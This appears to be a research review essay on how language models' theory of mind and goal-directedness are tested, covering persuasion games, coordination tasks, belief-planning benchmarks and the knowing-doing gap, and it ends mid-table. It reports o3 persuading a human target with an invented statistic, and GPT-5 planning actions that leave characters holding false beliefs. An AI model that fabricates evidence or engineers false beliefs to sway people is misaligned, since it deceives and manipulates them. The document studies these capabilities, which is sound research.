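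In one task, the first agent knows that a picture frame belongs on cabinet 43 but can't enter the kitchen, where the cabinet is. The second knows where the frame is but can't enter that room. The third can fetch the frame but doesn't know where it should go. The first agent needed to pass on the cabinet's number at once, but it worked on other jobs for 15 turns. Meanwhile, the second agent guessed cabinet 40 and told the third to put the frame there. The first agent sent the right number when the episode was nearly over.

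An AI coding agent writes these tasks, starting from a goal in a formal language. The goal may include a physical fact, such as the frame being on the cabinet, and a statement about knowledge, such as

K₁(K₂(the frame is on the cabinet)),

which means that agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows where the frame is. Software checks that the nesting is as deep as intended, up to three levels, and two language models judge whether the secrets and all the agents are really needed. At the end of an episode, the researchers turn the statements about knowledge into questions, such as what state agent 0 thinks the fridge is in.

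However, only the physical facts count towards completing the task. An agent can open the fridge, tell nobody and still meet that part of the goal. Agents therefore need to track beliefs because of how the secrets and restrictions divide up the work, and the formal nesting does not by itself guarantee that they must.

There are 150 standard tasks and 150 hard ones. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 40 tasks from each set, with three attempts at each. The table gives the average success rate for a single attempt.

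| Model | Standard: tasks | Standard: belief questions | Hard: tasks | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
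| Average | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that the models averaged 45.0% on the belief questions of the hard set, while none of them completed any hard task in all three attempts. These figures use different standards, since the first is for single attempts and the second requires three successes. A model with a 5% chance of success at each independent attempt will succeed three times running on about one task in 8,000. A fair comparison applies the same standard to both, and the gap on the hard set is large either way. For single attempts, the models averaged 45.0% on the belief questions and 5.2% on the tasks. For success in all three attempts, the figures are about 16% and zero.

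On the standard set, the average gap disappeared, and both Gemini models acted better than they answered. How the researchers built the hard set probably explains much of the difference. When the coding agent wrote new tasks for it, 90% of its examples were tasks that models had failed, compared with 80% for the standard set. This selects for tasks that are hard to carry out, but not for hard belief questions. The hard set is therefore good for finding failures, but not for measuring the gap in general. Some scores for Kimi, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek are also too low because their runs were incomplete and the researchers counted missing attempts as failures.

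### When the task is hard for other reasons

A model may fail in the house because it gets lost, runs out of turns or forgets a rule. Juneja and colleagues therefore first ran every task with all secrets revealed to all agents, and rejected any task the agents still failed. Without this check, 51% of the tasks were physically impossible even with full information. The real test allowed twice as many turns and messages as the trial run.

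This is a good control for navigation and handling objects, but it only shows that the agents in the trial could do the task, not that every model tested later could. The researchers acknowledge that weaker models need a clearer separation between the two kinds of skill. Revealing the secrets also removes most of the need to send messages, so the trial doesn't test whether a model can manage a small message budget. When the researchers examined 40 failures by hand, they attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In one of their examples, an agent wrote to a partner it wasn't allowed to contact, received an error message listing its permitted contact, and then wrote to the same partner again. That may be poor theory of mind, but it could equally be a failure to keep track of the rules.

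As a different control in their games, Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B (2024) its opponent's next move, so it only had to choose the best reply. Its regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors was 0.24, no better than the 0.21 it had achieved by reasoning step by step without being told. In the Prisoner's Dilemma its regret was 0.84, compared with 0.09 for the learning program. Adding an instruction to maximise its reward lowered this only to 0.77, but also removing the table of payoffs from the prompt lowered it to 0.24. The researchers suspect that the model struggled to reason over a long prompt. If so, much of the gap in these games has little to do with reasoning about the opponent. Good predictions still don't guarantee good play, but the games don't show that this is because models fail to use their beliefs.

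The household tasks need a control in which the agents still send messages but don't have to work out what to say or to whom. A researcher could leave the house, the secrets and the limits as they are, but tell the first agent to write to the second that the frame belongs on cabinet 43. The agents would still have to find their way, follow the rules and carry out the plan. If success rose from 5% to 60%, the main obstacle was deciding who needed to know what, but if it stayed near 5%, the main obstacle was something else.

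The timing of the belief questions also matters, because an agent that answers correctly at the end of an episode may not have had the answer when it needed to act. The researcher could copy the run just before the agent's first message and ask the copy which partner doesn't know the cabinet's number. If the copy answered correctly and the original agent still wrote to the wrong partner, or to nobody, that would be much stronger evidence that the model had the ability and did not use it.

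## Building a task that cannot be won without the faculty

A player doesn't need theory of mind to beat an opponent that always plays Rock. In a better task, a model could win only by working out what another agent knows and wants. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), Moore, Cooper and colleagues tried to build such a task, a persuasion game called MindGames. In February 2026 they published a follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, which used a newer model and had people as the targets of persuasion.

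### Predicting people and changing what they do

The game is based on an argument in *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022). In its example, Harold buys lunch from a food truck. He saw it in the north car park this morning, but it has since moved to the south one. His friend Grace can predict that he will go north without thinking about his beliefs. She only needs the rule of thumb that Harold goes wherever he last saw the truck.

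Now suppose Grace wants Harold to find the truck. She has noticed that he uses the south door whenever he goes to the south car park, so his use of that door is a good predictor of where he is going. But if she urges him to use it, he will walk out and turn north, because he still believes the truck is there. If she tells him to look out of the south window, he will see the truck and go to it. To choose the window over the door, Grace has to know what causes Harold's behaviour.

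Using theory of mind in this way is called *planning theory of mind*. Ho and colleagues argue that it takes more work than prediction, because the planner has to compare many possible actions and find one that leads to something unlikely to happen otherwise. They add that if Grace has to direct Harold to the truck every day, she can avoid this work by habitually repeating whatever worked before. A test of planning therefore has to change each time so that a player can't win by habit.

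### A game in which shortcuts lose

In MindGames, a persuader and a target discuss three proposals on a subject such as AI policy or school lunches. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine and has to get the target to choose a particular proposal. It can send up to eight messages and can't misstate any of the facts.

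In the basic version, the target is a program. It adds a point to a proposal for each known effect that matches its preferences, subtracts one for each that conflicts with them, and picks the proposal with the highest total. In a tie, it keeps the proposal it preferred earlier. GPT-4o sorts the persuader's messages into disclosed facts and questions about the target's information or preferences. The program replies from a script, answering questions truthfully but providing no information unless asked. Rhetoric has no effect on it.

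Moore and colleagues used software to generate games that met five conditions:

- The persuader knows every fact and prefers one proposal, say A.
- The target is missing four of the nine facts.
- With the facts it has, the target prefers a different proposal, say C.
- If it knew all the facts, it would prefer the remaining proposal, B.
- If it learned two particular facts, it would prefer A.

Here is an invented example. The target likes safety, speed and trust equally. The effects in brackets are the four it doesn't know about.

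| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Total at first | Total after two facts | Total after all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | (+1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | (+1) | (+1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | (−1) | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target starts out preferring C. If the persuader discloses that A raises speed and C lowers safety, A has the highest total and the target picks it. If the persuader adds that B raises both speed and trust, the target picks B.

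Most simple strategies fail. If the persuader discloses nothing, the target stays with C, and if the persuader discloses everything, the target chooses B. Praising only A doesn't work either, because it only ties A with C, and the target stays with C in a tie. The persuader also can't reuse the same facts in every game, since the target's values and knowledge change. If this target disliked speed, for example, learning that A raises speed would make A less appealing.

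A persuader can still win by luck. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two are harmful and five make no difference. If the persuader picks a fact at random n times, perhaps repeating some, its chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in square brackets is the chance of then picking both needed ones. The result is highest at six picks, where it is .22 × .34, or about 7.5%. This is approximate because in some games a single harmful fact only produces a tie. The researchers used a higher chance rate of 10% in their first experiment.

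The game has two versions. In the *hidden* version, the persuader has to ask what the target knows and wants. In the *revealed* version, the persuader is shown this information and can win with a single message. The facts and the arithmetic are the same in both, so a model that wins only the revealed version probably understands the rules and can do the sums.

Even so, a short program could win every hidden game without anything like a human understanding of minds. It would send two stock questions, one about what the target knows and one about what it likes, then try the 16 possible combinations of the four missing facts until it found one that led to A. Like the robot that raises an arm when it detects a red dot, it would pass because somebody had built it for the test. A win is therefore good evidence only if the model hasn't been trained on the game. The result is easier to interpret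 when a model wins the revealed version but loses the hidden one.

### Asking too little and disclosing too much

The main model in the 2026 study was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. It played about 200 games in each version. Moore and colleagues compared it with 124 people from their earlier study, who played a similar number of games. In the revealed version, o3 won 65% of its games and people won 22%. In the hidden version, o3 won 6%, no better than chance, and people won 29%.

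The messages give some idea of why. In the hidden version, people asked an average of 6.1 questions per game and disclosed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts. By the formula above, a persuader who disclosed two or three facts at random would win only about 2–5% of the time, so luck can't explain people's 29% win rate.

o3 did ask questions, but it could do so too late. In one published game, its opening message praised proposal A for speeding up the development of language models and raising public trust. It had disclosed four facts before it asked anything. When it finally asked about speed and trust, in its fourth message, it learned that the target disliked both. A person who won a hidden game began by asking what the target was choosing and what it liked and disliked.

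The order matters because the persuader can't take a fact back. Once the target has learned enough to settle on the proposal that suits it best, nothing will change its choice. The 2025 study found the same weakness in o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024, which disclosed 2.3 facts in its first message compared with people's 0.5. People also won more often when they talked for longer. None had won after one message, but 20% had by the third and 29% by the eighth. The models won about as often with one message as with eight.

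Because the game rewards withholding information, a model trained to be open with users might tell the target everything out of habit, even if it understood what the target wanted. Habit could be part of the explanation, but o1-preview could hold back facts when it knew which ones would do harm. It disclosed too much about an eighth of the time in the hidden version and almost never in the revealed one.

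Moore and colleagues concede several other explanations for o3's failure. It may have trouble planning over several steps, remembering what has come up or keeping track of who knows what. It may also rely on partners to volunteer information, as people usually do in the conversations that models learn from. GPT-4o also sometimes misclassified messages. In a check of 74 messages from all the experiments, it missed 8 of the 34 that disclosed a fact and 3 of the 17 that asked a question. Such errors affect both versions, so they can hardly explain the large difference between them, but the other explanations remain open.

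People won no more often when they could see the target's values than when they had to ask, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Some people lost every game and others won every game. The researchers suspect that many had trouble with the instructions, and a player may have to track up to 17 pieces of information. The hidden version therefore shows that some people can find out what a target wants and use it, but a low score doesn't show that someone lacks this ability.

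### Making the model choose between asking and disclosing

Follow-up tests by Moore and colleagues show that "absent" is too strong a word in their 2025 conclusion that planning theory of mind was "cleanly present in humans and absent in LLMs". They gave the models four variants of the hidden version, with 20 games each. One described the target as an automated system and avoided words such as "think" and "believe". Another hinted that the persuader might want to ask about the target's preferences. A third included an example of a perfectly played game, and the last made the model choose on every turn between asking a question and disclosing a fact.

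The hint did not help o1-preview. The model won 60% of the time with the example game and 80% when it had to choose between asking and disclosing, about as often as in the revealed version. The 80% figure comes from only twenty games, and its 95% interval runs from about 58% to 92%, but even the lower end is far above chance.

It seems o1-preview could ask the right questions and use the answers, but usually didn't do so on its own. The list of options removed that difficulty, and with it a large part of what the hidden version tests. Models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, asked many more questions in the variants, in some cases in every game, yet won no more often. They had also won at most 20% of the revealed games, so they apparently couldn't work out which facts to disclose even when they had the information.

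Moore and colleagues did not try the forced choice on o3, so it is unclear whether o3's 6% has the same cause. They interpret its failure as a sign that it relies on associations between situations and strategies rather than on a causal model of what the target thinks. That is possible, but a model that understood what the target thinks but rushed into its sales pitch would lose in the same way.

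### When the target is a person

Unlike the rational target, real people volunteer information, respond to rhetoric and sometimes change their minds about what they want. The 2026 study therefore replaced the program with people in two further experiments. In one, the researchers assigned the targets a role with set likes and dislikes, and paid them a bonus for choosing the proposal that best matched those values. In the other, the targets used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

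The table compares all three experiments. The questions and facts are averages per game in the hidden version.

| Target | Persuader | Won, hidden | Won, revealed | Questions asked | Facts disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Person playing a role | People | 34% | 35% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Person playing a role | o3 | 51% | 66% | 0.4 | 4.4 |
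| Person with own values | People | 37% | 54% | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Person with own values | o3 | 43% | 94% | 0.6 | 5.1 |

Against people, o3 asked almost no questions and still won about half of its hidden games. From the last experiment alone, a researcher might have concluded that o3 was at least as good as people at inferring mental states.

To find out how much of this success depended on choosing the right facts, the researchers calculated what the rational program would have chosen after the disclosures made in the role-playing experiment. In the hidden version, o3's messages and the human persuaders' messages would each have persuaded it in 2% of games, although people had won 29% of their games when they actually faced the program. People seem to find out what a target wants only when they have to.

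A model can persuade a person in several ways without carefully choosing facts. In one role-playing game about school lunches, the target preferred proposal A, which gave students more choice. Without asking about the target's values, o3 replied that studies show too much choice leads children to waste food, up to a fifth of trays, and that this would wipe out most of A's savings. The game included no such studies, only the direction of each effect, but the target wavered and eventually agreed to B.

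Rhetoric and error explain only part of the difference. The program always keeps its earlier choice in a tie, whereas a person may be happy to switch to an equally good option. In 20% of the role-playing games, the person and the program would have made different choices that were equally good for the target on the information disclosed. In another 19%, the person made a better choice than the program would have. Some targets also volunteered what they wanted, which reduced the need to ask. The 2% figure therefore makes the persuaders' choice of facts look worse than it was.

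Moore and colleagues' analysis gives little support to their suggestion that o3 may have succeeded partly by flooding targets with information. Once they controlled for the persuader and game version, they found no clear association between disclosing more facts and winning in either experiment with people. In the role-playing experiment, longer messages were associated with fewer wins. Something else about o3's arguments probably persuaded people, but the study doesn't identify it.

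The samples are small, mainly because the researchers excluded every game in which the target's initial choice differed from the program's. This removed 182 of 366 completed games with role-playing targets and 224 of 370 with targets who used their own values. With the latter targets, o3 was left with 23 hidden games and 18 revealed ones, so its 94% in the revealed version is 17 wins out of 18. Its lead over people was statistically significant in the revealed version of both experiments but not in the hidden version of either. When the researchers put the excluded games back, o3's lead in the hidden version became significant for targets with their own values, but those games may include targets who wanted the persuader's proposal from the start. The safest conclusion is that o3 persuaded people at least as well as other people did.

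### Control against realism

Success in an open task therefore doesn't show that the model used the faculty the researcher had in mind. The program tests only whether a persuader can find out what a target knows and wants and act on it, so the results are easy to interpret, which researchers call *internal validity*. The conversations with people have more *external validity*, meaning that the results are more likely to hold outside the laboratory, but success in them can come from theory of mind, a good argument, an invented statistic or an obliging listener.

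The better kind of task depends on what the researcher wants to know. A company worried that its chatbot could talk customers into bad decisions should use the realistic version, because the harm would be the same whether or not the chatbot understood its customers. A company that wants an assistant to notice when a user lacks a crucial fact needs something closer to the controlled version. It should not be reassured by o3's 94%, because users can't tell the assistant about a gap they don't know they have.

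Researchers can also combine the two. Moore and colleagues' recalculation with the rational program takes little work and shows how many wins in a realistic task would still be wins in a stricter one. Counting a model's questions is also easy. If a model does well but rarely asks about things it doesn't know, either its partners volunteer the information or it doesn't need it. In the role-playing experiment, o3 asked 2.2 questions per game in the revealed version, where it already had the answers, and 0.4 in the hidden version, where it needed them, which is hard to explain if its questions served a plan.

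### Changing beliefs without talking

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) introduces NCP-ExploreToM, a test much like the room with Sally and Anne. NCP stands for non-conversational planning. A model controls who goes where in a place such as a hotel or hospital, and can move objects, put them in containers or change their settings. It has to give the characters particular beliefs without telling them anything.

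In one example, Olivia has to end up in the cafeteria believing the laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. The solution is to take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception while she can't see it. Harder tasks combine up to three such goals, or require one person to hold a belief about what another believes.

Six models attempted 600 tasks each. Forty people did 15 tasks each, so every task had one human attempt. GPT-5, from August 2025, was the only model to beat people on the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, succeeding on about 80% compared with 55% for people. On the 160 tasks with only true beliefs, GPT-5 and people were about equal, at 87% and 89%.

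Slater and colleagues also turned every task into a set of questions about a story in which the goal had already been achieved. A model passed only if it answered all the questions correctly. The table shows the results for false-belief tasks, calculated from the published counts. The last two columns show how often a model succeeded when it had to act, split by whether it passed or failed the questions for the same task.

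| Model | Passed questions | Succeeded in acting | Acting, if it passed the questions | Acting, if it failed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 82% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 38% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 36% | 23% |

Of the four models, Gemini was the best at answering the questions and the worst at acting. Gemini and the two Claude models showed the familiar gap between literal and functional theory of mind. GPT-5 did not, but its answers were still a poor guide to its actions, because it succeeded on nearly three-quarters of the tasks whose questions it had failed. The researchers can't explain this, but one possibility they suggest is that companies increasingly train models to act as agents, which may make them better at tasks in that format.

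The comparison with people has some weaknesses, though they don't all favour GPT-5. The people used a click-and-drag picture of the rooms because people in a pilot had done unexpectedly badly with text, while the models had only text. The researchers also excluded people who failed two easy practice tasks. But participants who were paid £9 an hour for an online study may not try as hard as somebody whose job depends on what a colleague believes.

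GPT-5's success rate also varied more across the five settings than people's did, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points compared with about 1 point. The researchers take this as a possible sign that models rely more on familiar wording than on a single general ability. But the evidence for this interpretation is weak, because each setting had only 120 tasks and luck alone could produce differences of a few points.

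Slater and colleagues are encouraged that all the models were better at creating true beliefs than false ones, because creating false beliefs is the more dangerous skill. But GPT-5's result gives little reassurance, since its success rate was only about 8 points lower for false beliefs, while people's was 34 points lower.

### What GPT-5's success changes

Given this result, the 2025 conclusion that language models lack planning theory of mind needs to be qualified. GPT-5 can plan a series of actions that leaves someone with a chosen belief, including a false one, and it does so more reliably than the people in the study.

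However, the new test is closer to the revealed version of MindGames than to the hidden one. The instructions state which beliefs the model must produce. The characters go wherever the model sends them, believe what they see and assume nothing else. The model never has to find out what anybody already knows or wants, which is what o3 failed to do. o3 won 65% of the revealed games, so models were good at this kind of planning before GPT-5. The June study finds the same strength when the model has to arrange what people see instead of choosing facts.

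The test also has a shortcut. Because the characters believe whatever they last saw, a program could record who was in each room at each moment and search for a sequence of moves that produced the right record. Whether that counts as theory of mind depends on the definition, but it is simpler than reasoning about Harold, who might have heard about the truck from a colleague or stopped liking Lebanese food.

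Neither study gave GPT-5 or any later model the hidden version of MindGames. The 6% result is for o3, an April 2025 model that newer ones have long overtaken, so it doesn't show that they share the weakness. A researcher could test a current model fairly easily, since Moore and colleagues have published their code and the target is a program. The test should use new subjects and wording, in case the published conversations are in the model's training text.

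### Games that many skills can win

Competitions between agents look like a more natural way to test theory of mind, but they may not isolate it. *MINDGAMES* (2026), by the organisers and participants of a separate competition with the same name, covers 944 agents from 76 teams that played four games at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The games involve bluffing, cooperation, guessing what a partner means and predicting an opponent. A good mind-reader should have an advantage in all of them, but so should players with quite different strengths.

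In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among three battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. One team entered a network with only 6.8 million parameters, which won 78.4% of its games. The team used language models to help train it, but not to play. A network that small may simply have learned which ways of dividing troops tend to win.

Agents could often rise in the rankings just by breaking the rules less than their opponents did. In Codenames, a player gives one-word clues to help a partner find the right words on a board. In the final stage, 339 of 879 games ended because a player gave an illegal clue. In Secret Mafia, where villagers try to identify hidden enemies among six players, half of the games contained at least one error, such as trying to protect a player who was already out. The organisers warn that the Secret Mafia rankings partly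 measure how well agents avoid such errors.

Training on the games mattered as well. An open model with 8 billion parameters, which its team had trained by trial and error, won the unrestricted division for the other three games, beating an entry that used GPT-5 without such training. This doesn't show that the small model understands other minds better in general, and the model may not even understand them better in those games.

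Unlike MindGames, arenas have opponents who adapt and lie, but they would be more useful as tests of theory of mind if they had a revealed version, in which the agent sees the hidden information. Secret Mafia already has a rough one, because the mafia players know everyone's role and the villagers don't. One team's agent won 88–96% of its games as mafia, but only 16% as a villager before the team improved it and 60% afterwards. The two roles also have different goals and odds, so hidden information may not explain the whole gap. A better comparison would have the same agent play as a villager who can see everyone's role. If it still lost, its main problem would be something other than working out who was lying.

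## Telling a missing ability from an unused one

A language model playing a villager in Secret Mafia may lose because it can't work out who is lying, or because it could have but didn't. The result is the same, but a developer may need a better model in the first case and only a better prompt in the second.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, proposed a way to measure the difference. They define *goal-directedness* as how far a model uses the abilities it has toward the goal it was given:

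goal-directedness = (achieved return − random return) / (best return possible with the model's own abilities − random return).

The return is the model's score on the task. A model that acts at random has a goal-directedness of 0, and one that fully uses its abilities has a goal-directedness of 1, even if its abilities and its result are poor. A value above 1 means the researcher has underestimated what the model can do.

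### Estimating a model's best

The best possible return is hard to measure because nobody can observe it directly. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by testing the model on each part of the task separately.

In the simplest task, the model has three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall, and must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, or 0.9 cm for a 9 cm block. With five blocks, neighbours in height differ by only about 0.8 cm on average, so measuring each block once will often put them in the wrong order. Averaging nine readings of a 9 cm block reduces the standard deviation to 0.3 cm.

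In a separate subtask, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 towers:

1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's attempts at the tower task.
2. Add to each height an error drawn at random from those the model made in the subtask.
3. Pick the two blocks that now look tallest, and record their true combined height.
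4. Pick two blocks at random, and record their combined height too.

The average from step 3 is the best return possible with the model's own measuring skill, and the average from step 4 is the random return. For example, if random towers average 15.0 cm, full use of the model's measuring skill would give 17.4 cm, and the model builds a 16.2 cm tower, its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15.0) / (17.4 − 15.0) = 0.5. A model whose measuring skill allowed only 16.2 cm would score 1 for the same tower.

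In one of three harder tasks, the model is given the blocks' heights and must divide all the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. The subtasks test how many arrangements it can generate, how accurately it calculates their heights and whether it picks the best one. Another task also requires building the towers, with a 20% chance that an action is replaced by a random one and a 20% chance that a distracting Wikipedia passage appears. The last combines everything, including measuring the blocks.

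### Fewer measurements in a larger job

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Most of the tested models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so.

Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then without doing so built a tower that was not the best available. This is a very clear example of an unused ability, because the model could have measured again by repeating a command it had just used.

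Goal-directedness scores depended on more than task performance. No model did the building task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had very high goal-directedness scores because they built as well during the larger task as they did when building was their only task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when that was their only task but no better than the others during the larger task, which lowered their scores.

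The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, for how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling and how many measurements they took in the subtask. Goal-directedness may therefore be a trait in its own right, although block-stacking tests on eight models are weak evidence for this. Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

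Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in the two-block task improved its towers only a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the towers were far shorter than the model's measuring skill allowed. One possible reason for this gap is that developers also train models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with careful measuring.

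The measure assumes that a model makes a full effort on the subtasks. If the model is careless there too, the measure underestimates its ability and so overestimates its goal-directedness.

### Applying the measure to theory of mind

MindGames, the persuasion game, seems to provide the data for this measure. The success rate in the hidden version is the achieved return, and the rate in the revealed version could stand in for the best possible return. The table applies the formula to the published success rates, using both chance rates that Moore and colleagues give.

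| Persuader | Won, hidden | Won, revealed | Score if chance is 10% | Score if chance is 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 6% | 65% | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| People | 29% | 22% | 1.6 | 1.5 |

People can't use more ability than they have, so a score of 1.6 means the revealed version is not a true ceiling. It has its own demands, because a player must take in a table of someone else's knowledge and preferences all at once. Moore and colleagues suggest that working memory limits people here but not reasoning models. People also asked fewer questions in the revealed version (3.4 per game, compared with 6.1), and asking questions may have helped them keep track.

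The score for o3, −0.07, looks more sensible but has the opposite problem. The revealed version doesn't test whether o3 can find out what a target wants, so the score is the same whether o3 lost because it lacked that ability or because it didn't use it. If o3 lacks the ability, its true ceiling in the hidden version is close to chance. If o3 has it, as o1-preview apparently did when made to choose between asking and disclosing, the ceiling is much higher.

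A proper ceiling would need at least three subtasks:

- **Finding out:** the model has six messages and no proposal to promote, and must report what the target knows and likes.
- **Choosing:** given a description of a target, the model names the facts it would disclose.
- **Disclosing:** given two facts, the model writes a message that reveals them and nothing else.

The researcher would then simulate whole games, carrying the model's mistakes in each subtask into the next. As a made-up example, suppose the model gets a complete picture of the target in 80% of games, chooses the right facts in 90% of those, and discloses only those facts in 95% of the games where it does both. The ceiling on its win rate would be about 68%, ignoring lucky wins. If it still won only 6% of real games, that would be strong evidence of an unused ability. If it got a complete picture in only 5% of games, the ceiling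 would be near chance and the score's denominator close to zero, so the researcher should report a missing ability instead of a score.

### Reading beliefs from inside the model

Researchers can also estimate what a model could have done by looking at its internal state, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They train a small program, here called a decoder, to predict a fact about the situation from these numbers. If the decoder succeeds on new cases, the internal state contained that information.

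*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this method on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model from 2025. The model saw a text map of a grid with walls and moved one square at a time towards a goal. It chose worse moves on larger grids and in mazes, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. In grids that had a key but no door to unlock, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key.

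The decoder recovered a map of the grid from the model's internal state, with roughly 70% of squares correct. Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the figure probably overstates the evidence for it. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so a wrong move can easily match a wrong map by chance. The match rate was lowest in mazes (37.4%), where chance matches are less likely. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded one (about 87% compared with 82.5%), so the decoder must have missed some of the information the model was using.

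*The belief-action gap in language model agents*, an October 2026 follow-up by an overlapping team (Okcu, Wang and colleagues), compared the same model's moves before and after it reasoned. The researchers estimated how much value each move lost compared with the best move under the model's decoded beliefs. The average loss fell from 0.467 to 0.268 after reasoning, even though the decoded beliefs became less precise. The model could have been using its information better. But the researchers inferred the values from the model's own moves, and these estimates predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% by guessing. Some of the drop in loss may come from the estimates fitting the model's moves better after reasoning.

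Their interventions are more informative. When they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different position, the model usually preferred the move that went with the replacement. But when they edited its internal state at a point where a decoder could read how settled its choice was, the edits produced the intended move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than random edits did. So the model does not necessarily use the information that a decoder can read.

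In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) applied the method to beliefs about another player. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played repeated two-move games against an opponent who chose each move with a fixed probability. The researchers decoded each model's estimate of that probability and calculated the best reply to it. This reply would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

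Llama's goal-directedness can be calculated from the published figures. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best possible play scores 1, Llama scored 0.344. The best reply to its decoded belief closed 96.2% of the remaining distance, for a score of 0.975. Llama's goal-directedness was therefore 0.344/0.975, or about 0.35.

This ceiling is based on the model's own beliefs, but a program worked out the best reply. Llama might not have been able to do that calculation, especially as the prompt told it to answer with a single letter. Putting the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' moves but did not reliably raise their winnings, which also suggests that they had trouble choosing a reply. The decoded belief wasn't very sophisticated, since a simple count of the opponent's past moves gives nearly the same estimate.

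### The gap between knowing and doing

Researchers call it a *knowing-doing gap* when a model has or states the right answer but acts differently. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied this gap in Google's Gemma 2 models by having them choose among buttons with different average rewards. A good strategy is to score each button by its average reward so far, plus a bonus if it has rarely been pressed, and press the button with the highest score. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in those cases 64% of their actions were greedy, meaning they pressed the button that had given the best rewards so far.

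Training the models with rewards for good choices narrowed the gap. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports a similar test. When its reasoning was correct, Qwen 2.5 7B acted on it 41.6% of the time. PaperGuide-7B, a model trained to read research papers, did so 50.3% of the time. Choosing at random among the three options would give 33%. But the reasoning was correct in only 13.7% of steps for Qwen and 16.5% for PaperGuide-7B, so missing ability was a much bigger problem for these small models than unused ability.

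Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, judged each model against its own ability, as Everitt and colleagues do. They counted a calculator as necessary for a sum if the model got it wrong at least once in ten attempts without one. By this standard, four small Qwen3 and Llama models made the wrong choice about using the calculator on 26.5–54.0% of sums. Llama 3.2 3B mostly failed to use it when needed, while Qwen3 8B mostly used it when it didn't need to. Decoders could often predict from a model's internal states whether it needed the calculator, and in most of the wrong choices the model's action did not match this information.

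The gap also appears in newer models. In July 2026, Deb and Krishnan, in *STOCKTAKE*, had four of them manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and surges in demand, could cause trouble, and the model had to explain each week's order in writing. The researchers checked whether the explanations named the real problems. They also compared the model's costs with those of two programs:

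skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of model) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference program).

The simple rule tops up the stock to a fixed level and ignores all warning signs. The reference program gets the same weekly reports as the model, estimates the hidden conditions from them and tests possible orders against about 200 simulated futures.

| Model | Hidden problems noticed | Average skill |
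|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

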